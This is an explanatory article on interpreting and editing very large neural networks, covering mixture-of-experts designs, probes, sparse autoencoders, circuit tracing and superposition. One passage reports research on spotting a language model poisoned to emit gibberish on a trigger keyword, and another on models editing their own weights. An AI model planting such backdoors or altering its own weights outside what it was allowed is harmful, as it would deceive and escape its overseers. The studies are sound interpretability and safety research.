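# Interpreting, editing and retraining very large neural networks, and modular designs as an alternative

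## What is a very large neural network, and what would make one modular?

A large language model is an artificial neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. The network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, and the numbers in it, called parameters or weights, determine whether the output is gibberish or fluent prose. "Very large" has no agreed threshold, but the biggest models that anyone can download in late 2026 have between one and three trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the largest of them would take up 5.6 terabytes.

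Developers start with random parameter values instead of choosing them by hand. They feed in snippets of text and run an algorithm that adjusts the parameters to make the correct next word slightly more likely. They repeat this trillions of times, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*. Researchers can read every parameter of the resulting network and record the activity of every component for any prompt, but these records don't explain the network's behavior and are little help in predicting its response to a new prompt.

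People often complain that very large neural networks are too opaque to understand and too expensive to retrain. Some researchers propose building them from separate parts. Microsoft Research's *Toward modular models* contrasts "monolithic" models, which are hard to customise and edit, with modular ones, whose components have functions that people can easily interpret. Whether that contrast holds depends on what is inside the networks it calls monolithic.

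### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The Qwen3 models, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025, have a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that can be thousands of entries long, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

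Each layer performs two operations. Attention moves information between positions in the text: it is how the vector for "it" can pick up information about the noun that "it" stands for. The feed-forward layer then processes each position separately. Neither operation overwrites the vector. Each one computes an output and adds it to the running total:

r(l+1) = r(l) + attention output + feed-forward output

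Here r(l) is the vector at one position as it enters layer l. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the total into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model predicts from those scores. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) explains that researchers can split a prediction into contributions from individual components because the total is a sum. The split is approximate, because a normalisation step rescales the total just before the final matrix.

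The feed-forward layer contains the neurons. It multiplies its input by each of two matrices, passes one result through a smooth threshold function, and multiplies the two results together entry by entry. Each entry of the resulting list is a neuron. A third matrix holds a fixed output vector for each neuron, and the layer's output is the sum of these vectors, each scaled by how active its neuron is.

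Some of the largest recent models do not simply add up their layers' outputs. A standard residual stream gives every layer's output the same weight, so the total grows with depth and each layer's share shrinks. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) calls this problem dilution. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, replaces the sum with a mechanism called Attention Residuals. In the full form described in *Depth Memory* (2026), the input to each layer is a weighted average of all earlier outputs, with weights that depend on the outputs themselves. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, also changed the residual connections in its latest series, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The equation above is still a fair first description of these models, but a method that traces contributions through them has to account for the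 extra weights.

### Stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the data. The Qwen Team pretrained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens in three steps: over 30 trillion tokens of general text, then about 5 trillion richer in science, code and reasoning, then hundreds of billions from long documents. The last step increased the amount of text the model can handle at once from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens.

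A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training teaches it to follow them, and to reason and behave as its developers intend. Post-training includes fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which a procedure scores the model's own answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The Qwen Team alternated the two for its larger Qwen3 models. It fine-tuned on long worked solutions, applied reinforcement learning to mathematics and coding, fine-tuned again on a mixture of examples with and without written-out reasoning, and finished with reinforcement learning on general tasks. It trained the smaller models to imitate the larger ones, and found that this worked better than reinforcement learning and used less computation.

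Developers can therefore change a model substantially without starting again. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from October 2026, is a post-trained version of Kimi K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. It scores 61.2% on the company's internal test of long coding tasks, compared with 55.95% for K3. "Retraining" may mean repeating 36 trillion tokens of pretraining or running another round of post-training, and much of the argument about cost depends on which one people mean.

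### One token in a mixture-of-experts model

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces the single feed-forward layer with many smaller feed-forward networks, the experts, and adds a router that selects a few of them for each token. The output of such a layer is

y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

where x is the incoming vector, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ is the weight that the router assigns to that expert. For every expert that the router passes over, gᵢ is zero and the computer skips the calculation.

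One example is Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mid-sized model that interpretability and editing researchers often use. Qwen lists 48 layers, with 128 experts and 8 active per token. In each layer, a router stores one vector for each expert and takes the dot product of each with the token's vector, which gives 128 scores. It keeps the eight highest. In the formulation used in *MoEEdit* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the router then converts those eight scores into positive weights that sum to one, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. (If it kept only two scores, 2 and 1, the weights would be 0.73 and 0.27.) The eight experts each process the token's vector, and the layer adds their weighted outputs to the residual stream. The next layer has its own router and its own 128 experts, so it makes a new selection. The next token may go to quite different experts.

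The model has 30.5 billion parameters, of which 3.3 billion, or 11%, are active for each token. That share is higher than the 6.25% of experts that run because attention and the vocabulary matrices work on every token. These figures imply that the experts hold about 29 billion parameters and everything else about 1.5 billion. Each of the 6,144 experts therefore has roughly 4.7 million parameters, and one token passes through 384 experts. All 6,144 must stay in memory because the next token may need any of them, so the total parameter count determines how much memory the model needs, even though each token uses only the active ones for computation.

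Developers build mixture-of-experts (MoE) models for efficiency. The Qwen Team reports that its MoE base models perform about as well as its dense ones with a fifth of the active parameters.

### From 1991 to trillion-parameter models

Mixtures of experts were first meant to reduce interference, which slows a single network learning several subtasks because progress on one disturbs the others. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton trained several small networks together with a gating network that divided the cases among them, so that each learned to handle its own subset. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), by Noam Shazeer and colleagues, used experts to increase capacity instead. A router ran only a few experts out of as many as thousands, so the parameter count could grow enormously while the computation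 for each token stayed nearly constant.

Since then, developers have moved towards using more experts and making each one smaller. Herbst and colleagues measure this trend by routing sparsity, the number of active experts divided by the number of experts in the layer. A lower ratio means sparser routing. The ratio is 0.25 for Mixtral-8x7B, an early open model from Mistral, and 0.06 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Kimi K3 runs 16 of 896 experts, a ratio of 0.018, plus two shared experts that process every token.

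Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 2.8 trillion total parameters, 104 billion active ones, and 93 layers, all but one of them MoE layers. K3.1 Pro has the same total, and its weights have been public since 5 November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Two other open-weight models are smaller. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, stores 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion per token, according to ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026). Meta's Muse Spark Open stores 816 billion and uses 42 billion, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026). Each of these models uses about 4 to 5% of its parameters for any one token, so the largest open models would already be modular if running a small part of a network at a time were enough to make it so.

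### Three meanings of "modular"

People use "modular" in at least three senses, and often switch between them when arguing for modular design. It can mean sparse computation, where only some parts of the network run for a given input. It can mean distinct function, where each part does an identifiable job that the others do not. Or it can mean replaceability, where someone can remove or replace a part with little effect on the rest. Software engineers mostly mean replaceability, and usually get distinct function too, because they design the parts that way.

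MoE models are sparse by construction, but that guarantees neither of the other properties. Suppose a router sorted the vocabulary at random into 16 groups and gave each group its own eight experts. The layer would be exactly as sparse as one in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but each expert would serve a random set of words and have no job that anyone could name. Real routers learn their assignments, so real experts should be more coherent than that. But the training objective rewards accurate prediction and reasonably even use of the experts, not a division of labour that a person could describe. Only experiments can show how far one emerges anyway, and the boundaries between experts are not a reliable guide to it. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that the neurons most important for a given domain, such as medicine or code,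 were spread over experts that also serve other domains.

Having a distinct function does not make a part replaceable. Suppose that one expert did nothing but close brackets in LaTeX, the typesetting language. It would still add its output to the residual stream in a form that later layers had adapted to during joint training. If a developer changes that expert, routers in later layers receive different vectors and may select different experts, an effect known as routing shift. A part can also be replaceable without being understood. A developer can swap one separately trained component for another even if nobody knows what the neurons in either one compute.

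Microsoft Research's main argument for modular models is that their modules can be replaced. It says a developer who discovers that one module learned from private or copyrighted data could remove that module without retraining the rest. The modules in this proposal are models that different teams fine-tune independently, with a routing mechanism added afterwards. In an ordinary MoE model, the router and the experts are trained together from the start, so evidence about one design does not carry over to the other. Microsoft Research describes these advantages as potential and says they still need substantial research.

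### Three claims about size

Critics of very large neural networks say that size makes them harder to interpret, harder to edit, and more expensive to update. These are separate claims, and one can be true when another is false.

Interpreting a network means trying to find out which features it represents and what it does with them. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this word is a verb" or "this text is computer code". Researchers often look for a feature as a direction in the space of activations. The further an activation vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present.

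A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features, and monosemantic if it responds to one. A polysemantic neuron's activity alone does not show which of its features is present.

One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons or dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. This overlap causes some interference between features. A larger network has more features to store but also more dimensions to store them in, so it is not obvious in advance whether growth makes the interference better or worse.

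Editing means changing one fact or behaviour while leaving everything else as it was. People usually edit a network because full retraining costs too much and because, as Gu and colleagues note, broad fine-tuning can damage unrelated abilities. This damage is called catastrophic forgetting: a network loses earlier abilities when it trains on something new. It happens because the old and new abilities depend on many of the same parameters, and the new training data may contain nothing that keeps those parameters at their old values.

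Updating a network takes computation roughly proportional to its active parameters for each training token, and the hardware has to hold all the parameters, including the inactive ones. No comparable rule connects the parameter count to the difficulty of interpreting or editing a network. A network ten times larger might contain ten times as much to explain, or it might have enough room to keep its features further apart and be disturbed less by an edit.

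## How do researchers find out what a large network computes?

Some researchers study a language model only from the outside, by trying different prompts and observing the answers, an approach Quanta Magazine compares to behavioural psychology. Others work in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the activations and weights inside the model. Learning that a network holds a piece of information takes them little work, but learning what the network does with it takes much more.

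### Probing

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents the language of the text it is reading. She collects a few thousand passages, half of them French, runs each one through the model, and saves the activation vector at one layer. She then trains a probe, usually a very simple classifier:

p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the saved vector, w and b are learned numbers, and σ converts the result into a probability that the text is French. If the probe correctly classifies passages it was not trained on, the layer holds the information in an easily readable form, and w is a candidate for the "French" direction.

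For activations 4,096 entries long, the probe has 4,097 parameters and takes seconds to train. Nearly all the computation goes into running the model once per passage, so it grows roughly with the number of active parameters. Choosing what to look for is harder, because someone has to think of the property and label examples of it. A probe can't find a feature that nobody had in mind.

An ordinary probe can use every entry of the vector, so it does not show whether the feature is represented by one neuron or spread across hundreds. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) used k-sparse probes, in which the classifier can use only k neurons. Trying every set of k neurons would take too long, so researchers first rank the neurons, for example by how much their average activity differs between French and other text, and then fit the probe on the top k.

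If a probe succeeds at k = 1, the neuron it uses is probably dedicated to the feature. If the network stored "French" in superposition, each neuron involved would also fire for unrelated features, and a probe that used only one of them would mistake a lot of English or computer code for French. The neuron may still respond to something missing from the test passages, however, or may really detect accented letters. If accuracy instead climbs slowly as k increases, the feature is spread across multiple neurons. Herbst and colleagues use k-sparse probes to compare neurons in experts with those in dense models.

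No probe, sparse or not, shows that the model uses the information the probe finds. Layers add to the residual stream without erasing it, so a lot of information about the input survives whether or not a later layer uses it. A flexible probe can also learn part of the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave words arbitrary labels and found that some probes learned those too. They recommended comparing a probe's accuracy on the real property with its accuracy on the arbitrary labels.

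### Ablation

Researchers can test whether a network uses a particular neuron, attention head or expert by ablating it. They replace its output with zero or with its average value, run the same text again and compare the predictions. If ablating a neuron that seems to respond to French makes the model worse at French and nothing else, the model was relying on that neuron for French.

An ablation that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because the component may be useless or another component may have taken over its function. An ablation that damages performance can also mislead. The component may never output zero in normal operation, so later layers may be failing only because their input is unfamiliar. Replacing the component's output with its average instead of zero reduces this problem but does not remove it.

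Ablation needs one run per component per prompt. For each prompt, testing the experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B one at a time takes 6,144 runs, and testing every pair, to catch experts that can substitute for each other, takes almost 19 million. Gradients require less computation, because a single backward pass through the network gives a rough estimate of the effect of a small change to each component. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, warns that raw gradients can be discontinuous or sensitive to slight perturbations, so techniques such as Integrated Gradients average many gradients, which requires more computation than a single pass.

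### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to produce the list of features without anyone naming them first. It has an encoder, a decoder and a loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list f, and ReLU sets every negative entry to zero. The decoder reconstructs x by adding up directions, one per entry of f, each scaled by that entry's value. These directions are the dictionary. The first part of the loss penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes activity in f, so that training leaves only a few entries active per token. Without the second penalty, a dictionary with more directions than x has dimensions could reconstruct x perfectly, but its directions would mean nothing. Training also fixes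 the length of each direction, because otherwise it could reduce the penalty by shrinking f and lengthening the directions. Many newer versions drop the activity penalty and keep only the k largest entries.

A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE but is trained to predict a feed-forward layer's output from that layer's input. It therefore approximates a step of the network's computation, whereas an SAE describes the network's state at one point. This makes a transcoder more useful for tracing how one feature leads to another.

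These dictionaries are large. For a model with vectors 4,096 entries long, a dictionary of 131,072 features has an encoder and a decoder that each hold 131,072 × 4,096 numbers, or about 537 million, for a total of about 1.07 billion parameters. One dictionary for each of 32 layers takes about 34 billion, over four times as many as the 8 billion in the model itself. If the number of features per dimension stays at 32, dictionaries and dense layers both grow with the square of the width, so this ratio stays roughly constant as models get wider. But nobody knows whether 32 is the right number, and if larger models represent more features per dimension, the dictionaries must grow faster than the models.

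Saving the activations of all 32 layers as training data, at two bytes per number, takes 262 kilobytes per token, or 262 terabytes for a billion tokens. Google DeepMind's first Gemma Scope release (2024), mostly for models of 2 and 9 billion parameters, took more than a fifth as much computation as training GPT-3. Gemma Scope 2 (December 2025) includes SAEs and transcoders for the Gemma 3 models, which have from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data for it and trained over a trillion dictionary parameters. The largest Gemma 3 model is about a hundredth the size of Kimi K3.

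Critics doubt that the results of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) justify the effort. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B from different random starting values, and the dictionaries shared only about 30% of their features. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found that plain linear probes detected harmful intent in prompts better than classifiers built on SAE features. They decided to give SAE research a lower priority, although the company later published Gemma Scope 2.

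In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) reply that probes should be expected to win because they have labelled examples of what they are supposed to detect, while dictionaries are for cases where nobody has labels yet. This seems right about the comparison with probes, but it does not address the finding about random starts. That finding matters most for discovery, because a feature missing from one dictionary may appear in the next. Its absence is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks it.

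### Naming the features

A trained dictionary is a list of unnamed directions. The 32-layer example above has 4.2 million of them, and a person who spent ten seconds on each would need about 16 months of continuous work.

Researchers therefore use two language models to label features. An explainer is given the passages that activate a feature most strongly, with the active tokens marked, and writes a short description such as "legal disclaimers". A scorer is then given only the description and some new passages, and predicts where the feature will be active. The description scores higher the more closely these predictions match the feature's real activity. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, did this for all 307,200 feed-forward neurons of GPT-2 XL. Just over 1,000 of them, about 0.3%, got descriptions that scored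 at least 0.8 out of 1. Later researchers found a test that needs less compute, in which the scorer only has to pick out the passages that activate the feature from a mixed set.

Labeling features takes more work as their number grows, and the labels are incomplete. A feature's strongest activations may fit the label "legal disclaimers" while its weaker ones, which are far more common, fit no clear pattern. Labels also describe only what activates a feature, not how the feature affects later layers.

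A more direct approach is to train a language model, called an activation oracle, to answer questions about another model's activations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the public oracles for Qwen3 often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and confidently made up details when pressed. In many apparent successes, the oracle recovered the text near the activation and paraphrased it.

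### Circuit tracing

Circuit tracing combines these tools to explain a single answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They replace the feed-forward layers with transcoders, run one prompt, and record which features are active. They then hold the attention patterns and the normalisation fixed at the values from that run, so that one feature's influence on another equals the first feature's activity multiplied by the match between the direction it writes and the direction the second reads. They draw these influences as arrows in a graph whose points are the features. They remove the weak arrows, add points for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce, and test the remaining graph by changing features in the original model.

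In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph ran from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin". When they swapped the Texas features for California ones, the output changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, and much stronger evidence than a probe for "Texas" could have given.

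Most behaviour is harder to trace. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graph captured only part of the computation. When transcoders replaced the feed-forward layers of a smaller research model, its most likely next token matched the original's about half the time. Each graph covers one prompt, and a person needs hours to understand it even if the prompt is only a few dozen words long.

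Transcoders also require more compute as models get larger. In Anthropic's cross-layer version, each feature reads from one layer and writes to that layer and every later one. A 32-layer model then needs 528 decoders instead of 32, and the 34-billion-parameter dictionary described earlier grows to about 300 billion parameters.

Because the method freezes attention, it also cannot explain why the model attended to "Dallas". The interpretability company Goodfire avoids this limitation by splitting the weight matrices themselves into simpler pieces. Its method, VPD, treats attention like any other layer, and found about 10,000 pieces in the 24 matrices of one small network. Some of them carry out recognisable attention algorithms, such as attending to the previous token.

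### Language models that read weights

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported that a language model could often work out what a network computes without any of these methods. They printed the weights of small networks as text and asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra what the networks had learned to do. Without tools, it named the right game for all four of their game-playing networks, one of which had 17,253 weights.

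Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the test at the Alan Turing Institute and got 12 right answers out of 12. Accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the weights, so Astra does read them. It mostly reads the first layer. Each input to these networks stands for one kind of object in one cell of a 10 × 10 grid. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, used three lines of Python to turn the first-layer weights into a heatmap, where the paddle in Breakout appears as a row along the bottom. Goworek and colleagues also trained networks on new games. For Whac-A-Mole, Astra found all nine holes in every run, but it mistook the action that whacks a mole for one that the player avoids.

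Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, tested the limits of this ability. They trained networks to predict deaths among simulated patients and planted a relationship in each, such as a risk that rises only when two laboratory values are both high. Without tools, Astra recovered the relationship in all 12 runs on networks of 353 weights. At 3,457 weights, it found the two-value relationship in one run out of three. The game networks are larger but easier to read, because a paddle is visible in the first layer, while an interaction between two inputs has to be worked out through all the layers. With a tool for running calculations, Astra succeeded in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights. It did just as well when the tool hid the weights and gave it only the network's predictions. These networks have at most 20 inputs, so an auditor can test them fairly thoroughly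 from outside, which nobody can do with a language model.

Some of the successes come from guessing. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) points out that a network with 32 × 32 inputs and ten outputs looks like one trained on CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, before anyone reads a weight. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the middle layers of three small models trained on English, romanised Japanese and Python code. Claude answered "English" in all 15 runs. But it included the correct attention head for copying earlier text in all 15, so it could work out structure from weights even when it could not tell what the training data was.

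The results on hidden faults matter most for safety, but they are limited. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra two 190-million-parameter language models, one of which they had poisoned so that it wrote gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. They told Astra only that one was poisoned. Astra picked the right one in 10 of 10 runs when the poison had been mixed in throughout training, and in 7 of 10 when it was added only at the end. It never found the keyword or described the gibberish. Hindustan Times notes that the networks in the original post are thousands of times smaller than Astra.

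### Repairing a model by editing its weights

In the best-known result from the post by Takehi and colleagues, Astra repaired Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small reasoning model that tends to repeat itself until it runs out of tokens. Astra had the model's weights in a Python session and could run it on up to 50 batches of practice problems, but had no gradients. It wrote pairs of looping and normal texts, compared the activations, and traced the loops to one direction that the feed-forward parts of layers 15 and 19 write into the residual stream. It then subtracted that direction from 131,072 weights, 0.016% of the model. The score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of answers that hit the token limit fell from 93% to 33%. The session took about 20.3 hours, according to Inc. Russia.

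The edit helped the model by stopping its loops and taught it no mathematics. As evidence, Maier (2026) reports in *Weight-Space Programming* that the control, Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, went from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. Maier also notes that each budget had only one session and that the 25-batch session reached just 14.1%, so luck may have played a large part. The post did not compare the edit with methods of stopping the loops that need less computation.

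*A Bias in Disguise* (2026) compares Astra's edit with one found with ordinary gradients, which changes only 1,398 weights. The gradient edit scored 39.5% with a limit of about 4,000 tokens per answer. Astra's edit needed around 20,000 tokens per answer to overtake it, and led by 5 to 6 points at the full limit of 32,768.

Kundu got a similar gain from a completely different change, which acted on the model's output. Claude Opus 5.5 raised the same model from 6.7% to between 51.4% and 58.1% in three sessions, including one with only 10 batches. Its edits made the choice of the next token more random, which helps to break loops, and changed the scores of the word "Wait" and of the marker that ends the model's reasoning. The added randomness accounted for about a third of the gain. A successful repair is therefore weak evidence for the diagnosis behind it, because two unrelated edits fixed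 the same fault about equally well.

### A model that edits itself

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, removed the stronger outside model. They gave Qwen3.5-27B its own weights, its graded answers to practice problems, 200 runs of Python code and 20 chances to run itself, and they blocked gradients. In one session, the model compared its activations on answers that finished with those on answers that ran out of tokens. Its first edits, to late layers, made things worse. It then moved to layer 8 and weakened the direction u that separated the two groups by 5%:

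W ← W − 0.05 u uᵀ W

Here W stands for each of the two matrices through which that layer writes to the residual stream. Accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

Fan and colleagues then added a check on reserved problems before each submission and ran eight more sessions. The model withdrew its edit in five of them. Two of the three edits it submitted clearly raised accuracy, by 4.0 and 6.6 points. The larger gain, to 63.8%, came from adding 0.5 to one setting in every linear-attention layer, after which fewer answers ran out of tokens. Each session started from the original weights, so no edit built on an earlier one, though Fan and colleagues emphasise that accuracy only rose over the eight sessions. Smaller models in the same family did worse. The 2B model made no edit, and the 4B and 9B models added random noise to their weights. The 9B model submitted the result, and its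 accuracy fell from 47.5% to zero.

In a second task, Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the 27B model with strong noise, which cut its accuracy to zero, and told the model only that some values were corrupted. The model found the damaged matrix by comparing the largest weight in each matrix with the typical weight, then capped the extreme values there and in 19 other matrices. Accuracy recovered to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. When they applied only the change to the matrix the model had identified, accuracy reached 55.0%, so the 19 extra changes had done harm. The fault was also easy to find, because its largest weight was 1,397 times the median of its matrix, while the ratio was no higher than 162 in any other matrix of that kind. A fault that ordinary training had spread thinly over many matrices would not produce such an outlier.

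## Do networks become harder to interpret as they grow?

People who say that larger networks are harder to interpret may mean that there is more to examine, that each neuron or feature is less clear, or that researchers can explain a smaller share of the network's behaviour. Each of these can change without the others. A network with ten times as many neurons takes about ten times as much labelling, even if every neuron is clear. Researchers who have labelled every neuron may still not know why the network gave a particular answer, because the answer depends on how thousands of neurons combine.

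Most of the pessimism has been about clarity, and the main reason for it is superposition.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a network has to store three features, A, B and C, in a vector with only two entries. It could give A and B an entry each and drop C. Alternatively, it could give all three a direction in the plane, 120° apart. To read a feature back, it takes the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction. Directions of length one that lie 120° apart have a dot product of −0.5, so each feature disturbs the readings of the other two. If an active feature has the value 1, the readings are:

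| Active features | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the network recovers A perfectly when A is alone. When A and B are active together, the network recovers each at half strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out.

Sharing therefore works well for features that rarely coincide. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more coincide on about 0.03% of inputs. A network that dropped C would be wrong on the 1% of inputs where C occurs. The average squared error is about 66 times smaller with sharing than with dropping C. But if each feature is active on more than about 46% of inputs, sharing is worse than dropping C.

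Elhage and colleagues (2022) found the same trade-off in *Toy Models of Superposition*, part of Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*. They trained tiny networks to compress a list of features into a few dimensions and then reconstruct it. When the features were common, the networks represented only the most important ones, each in its own dimension. As the features became rarer, the networks packed in more of them, and their directions formed regular shapes such as opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons. The pentagon fits five concepts into two neurons, but *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains that if "dog" and "heart" are active together, the network may treat the result as "apple".

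A network that stores more features than it has neurons must have some polysemantic neurons. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* points out that the reverse does not follow. Polysemanticity is an observation about what activates a neuron, and superposition is only one possible explanation for it. The observer may instead have missed what the activating inputs have in common.

### Features per dimension

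Let n be the number of features and d the number of dimensions, and give every feature a direction of length one. Square the dot product of one feature's direction with each of the others and add up the squares. Averaged over all the features, this total overlap is at least

n/d − 1

The proof uses an n × n table of all the dot products, with ones on the diagonal. Because the directions lie in d dimensions, the table has at most d nonzero eigenvalues, and these sum to n. Their squares therefore sum to at least n²/d, and the squares of the table's entries have the same sum. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal and dividing by n gives a minimum of n/d − 1 for the average feature's sum of squared overlaps. The triangle meets this limit exactly, since each feature has two overlaps whose squares are 0.25 each, and their sum, 0.5, equals 3/2 − 1.

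The formula for the minimum overlap does not include the parameter count. A network with 4,096 dimensions and 131,072 features has a total overlap of at least 31 per feature. If the width and the number of features both double, each layer has about four times as many parameters, but the minimum is still 31. If the number of features quadruples along with the parameters, the minimum rises to 63. It falls if the network runs out of new features worth storing. Adding layers without widening them adds parameters but does not add dimensions to the residual stream.

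The harm from this overlap depends on how many features are active at once. If each of the 131,072 features is active on one token in a thousand, independently of the others, the overlap typically shifts a reading by about 0.18, compared with a signal of 1 from an active feature. Researchers chose 131,072 as a dictionary size, so it is not evidence of how many features a model has.

### The valley of confused abstractions

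Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of the first researchers in mechanistic interpretability, sketched a curve for a talk in about 2017 showing how interpretability changes as models get stronger. The curve starts high because simple models are easy to understand. It then drops into what Olah called the valley of confused abstractions, where a network has half-learned concepts that match nothing a person would use. It rises as the concepts become crisper, and falls again when the model's abstractions go beyond human ones. Olah later described the sketch as a vague intuition that people shouldn't take too seriously, though he did think some models had become harder to understand and then easier.

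Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, doubted that Olah's curve holds for language models. He had studied a tiny transformer trained on modular addition and found it very clean. He guessed that discrete inputs such as words lend themselves to tidy algorithms, while an image model has to use many parameters to turn pixels into meaningful features. But the curve also predicts that tiny models will be clean, so this example doesn't show whether the curve holds for language models, or whether larger ones ever get out of its valley.

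Olah also thought language was different, but his reason was that its features tend to be rarer than those of images. In the triangle example, sharing dimensions is useful because the features are rare. If the same holds in large networks, training should pack more features into each dimension of a language model than of an image model.

### Measurements from 2023

The first large test of size used image models. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel recruited more than 1,900 people to study 767 units from nine networks. For each unit, a participant saw some images that activate it strongly and others that activate it weakly, then picked which of two new images would activate it more. With natural images as the examples, people scored about 80% on every network, compared with 50% for guessing. Network size made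 almost no difference between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, and neither did training on 400 million images instead of one million. People scored slightly lower on the newest designs than on the oldest, GoogLeNet from 2014.

The 80% score overstates how interpretable the units are, because the new images came from the extremes of each unit's range. Scores dropped sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme images. The largest network they tested was over 300 times smaller than Qwen3-30B-A3B, so the results don't rule out a recovery in interpretability at much larger sizes.

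In the same 2023 work that labelled every neuron of GPT-2 XL, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI scored explanations for neurons in GPT-3-style language models of 98 million to 6.7 billion parameters. The scores tended to fall as the models grew, partly because neurons in later layers got worse explanations and larger models have more late layers.

By the end of that year many researchers had stopped trying to interpret networks neuron by neuron. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding and trained sparse autoencoders instead. In the small model it studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on its rubric, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it.

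### Neurons re-examined

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI labelling project and now works at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this verdict was mostly wrong. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a dense model, he counts each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

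Cammarata's most direct evidence about size comes from InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). He and his colleagues had once found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. He retrained it with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and all of them were broadly interpretable. A small version has one neuron for cars in general, while a large one has separate neurons for many kinds of car. If small networks relied on superposition, a small version should have had neurons that combined cars with something unrelated, but Cammarata found coarser concepts instead. On this account, growth makes neurons more specific and easier to recognise, at least in image models with a good architecture.

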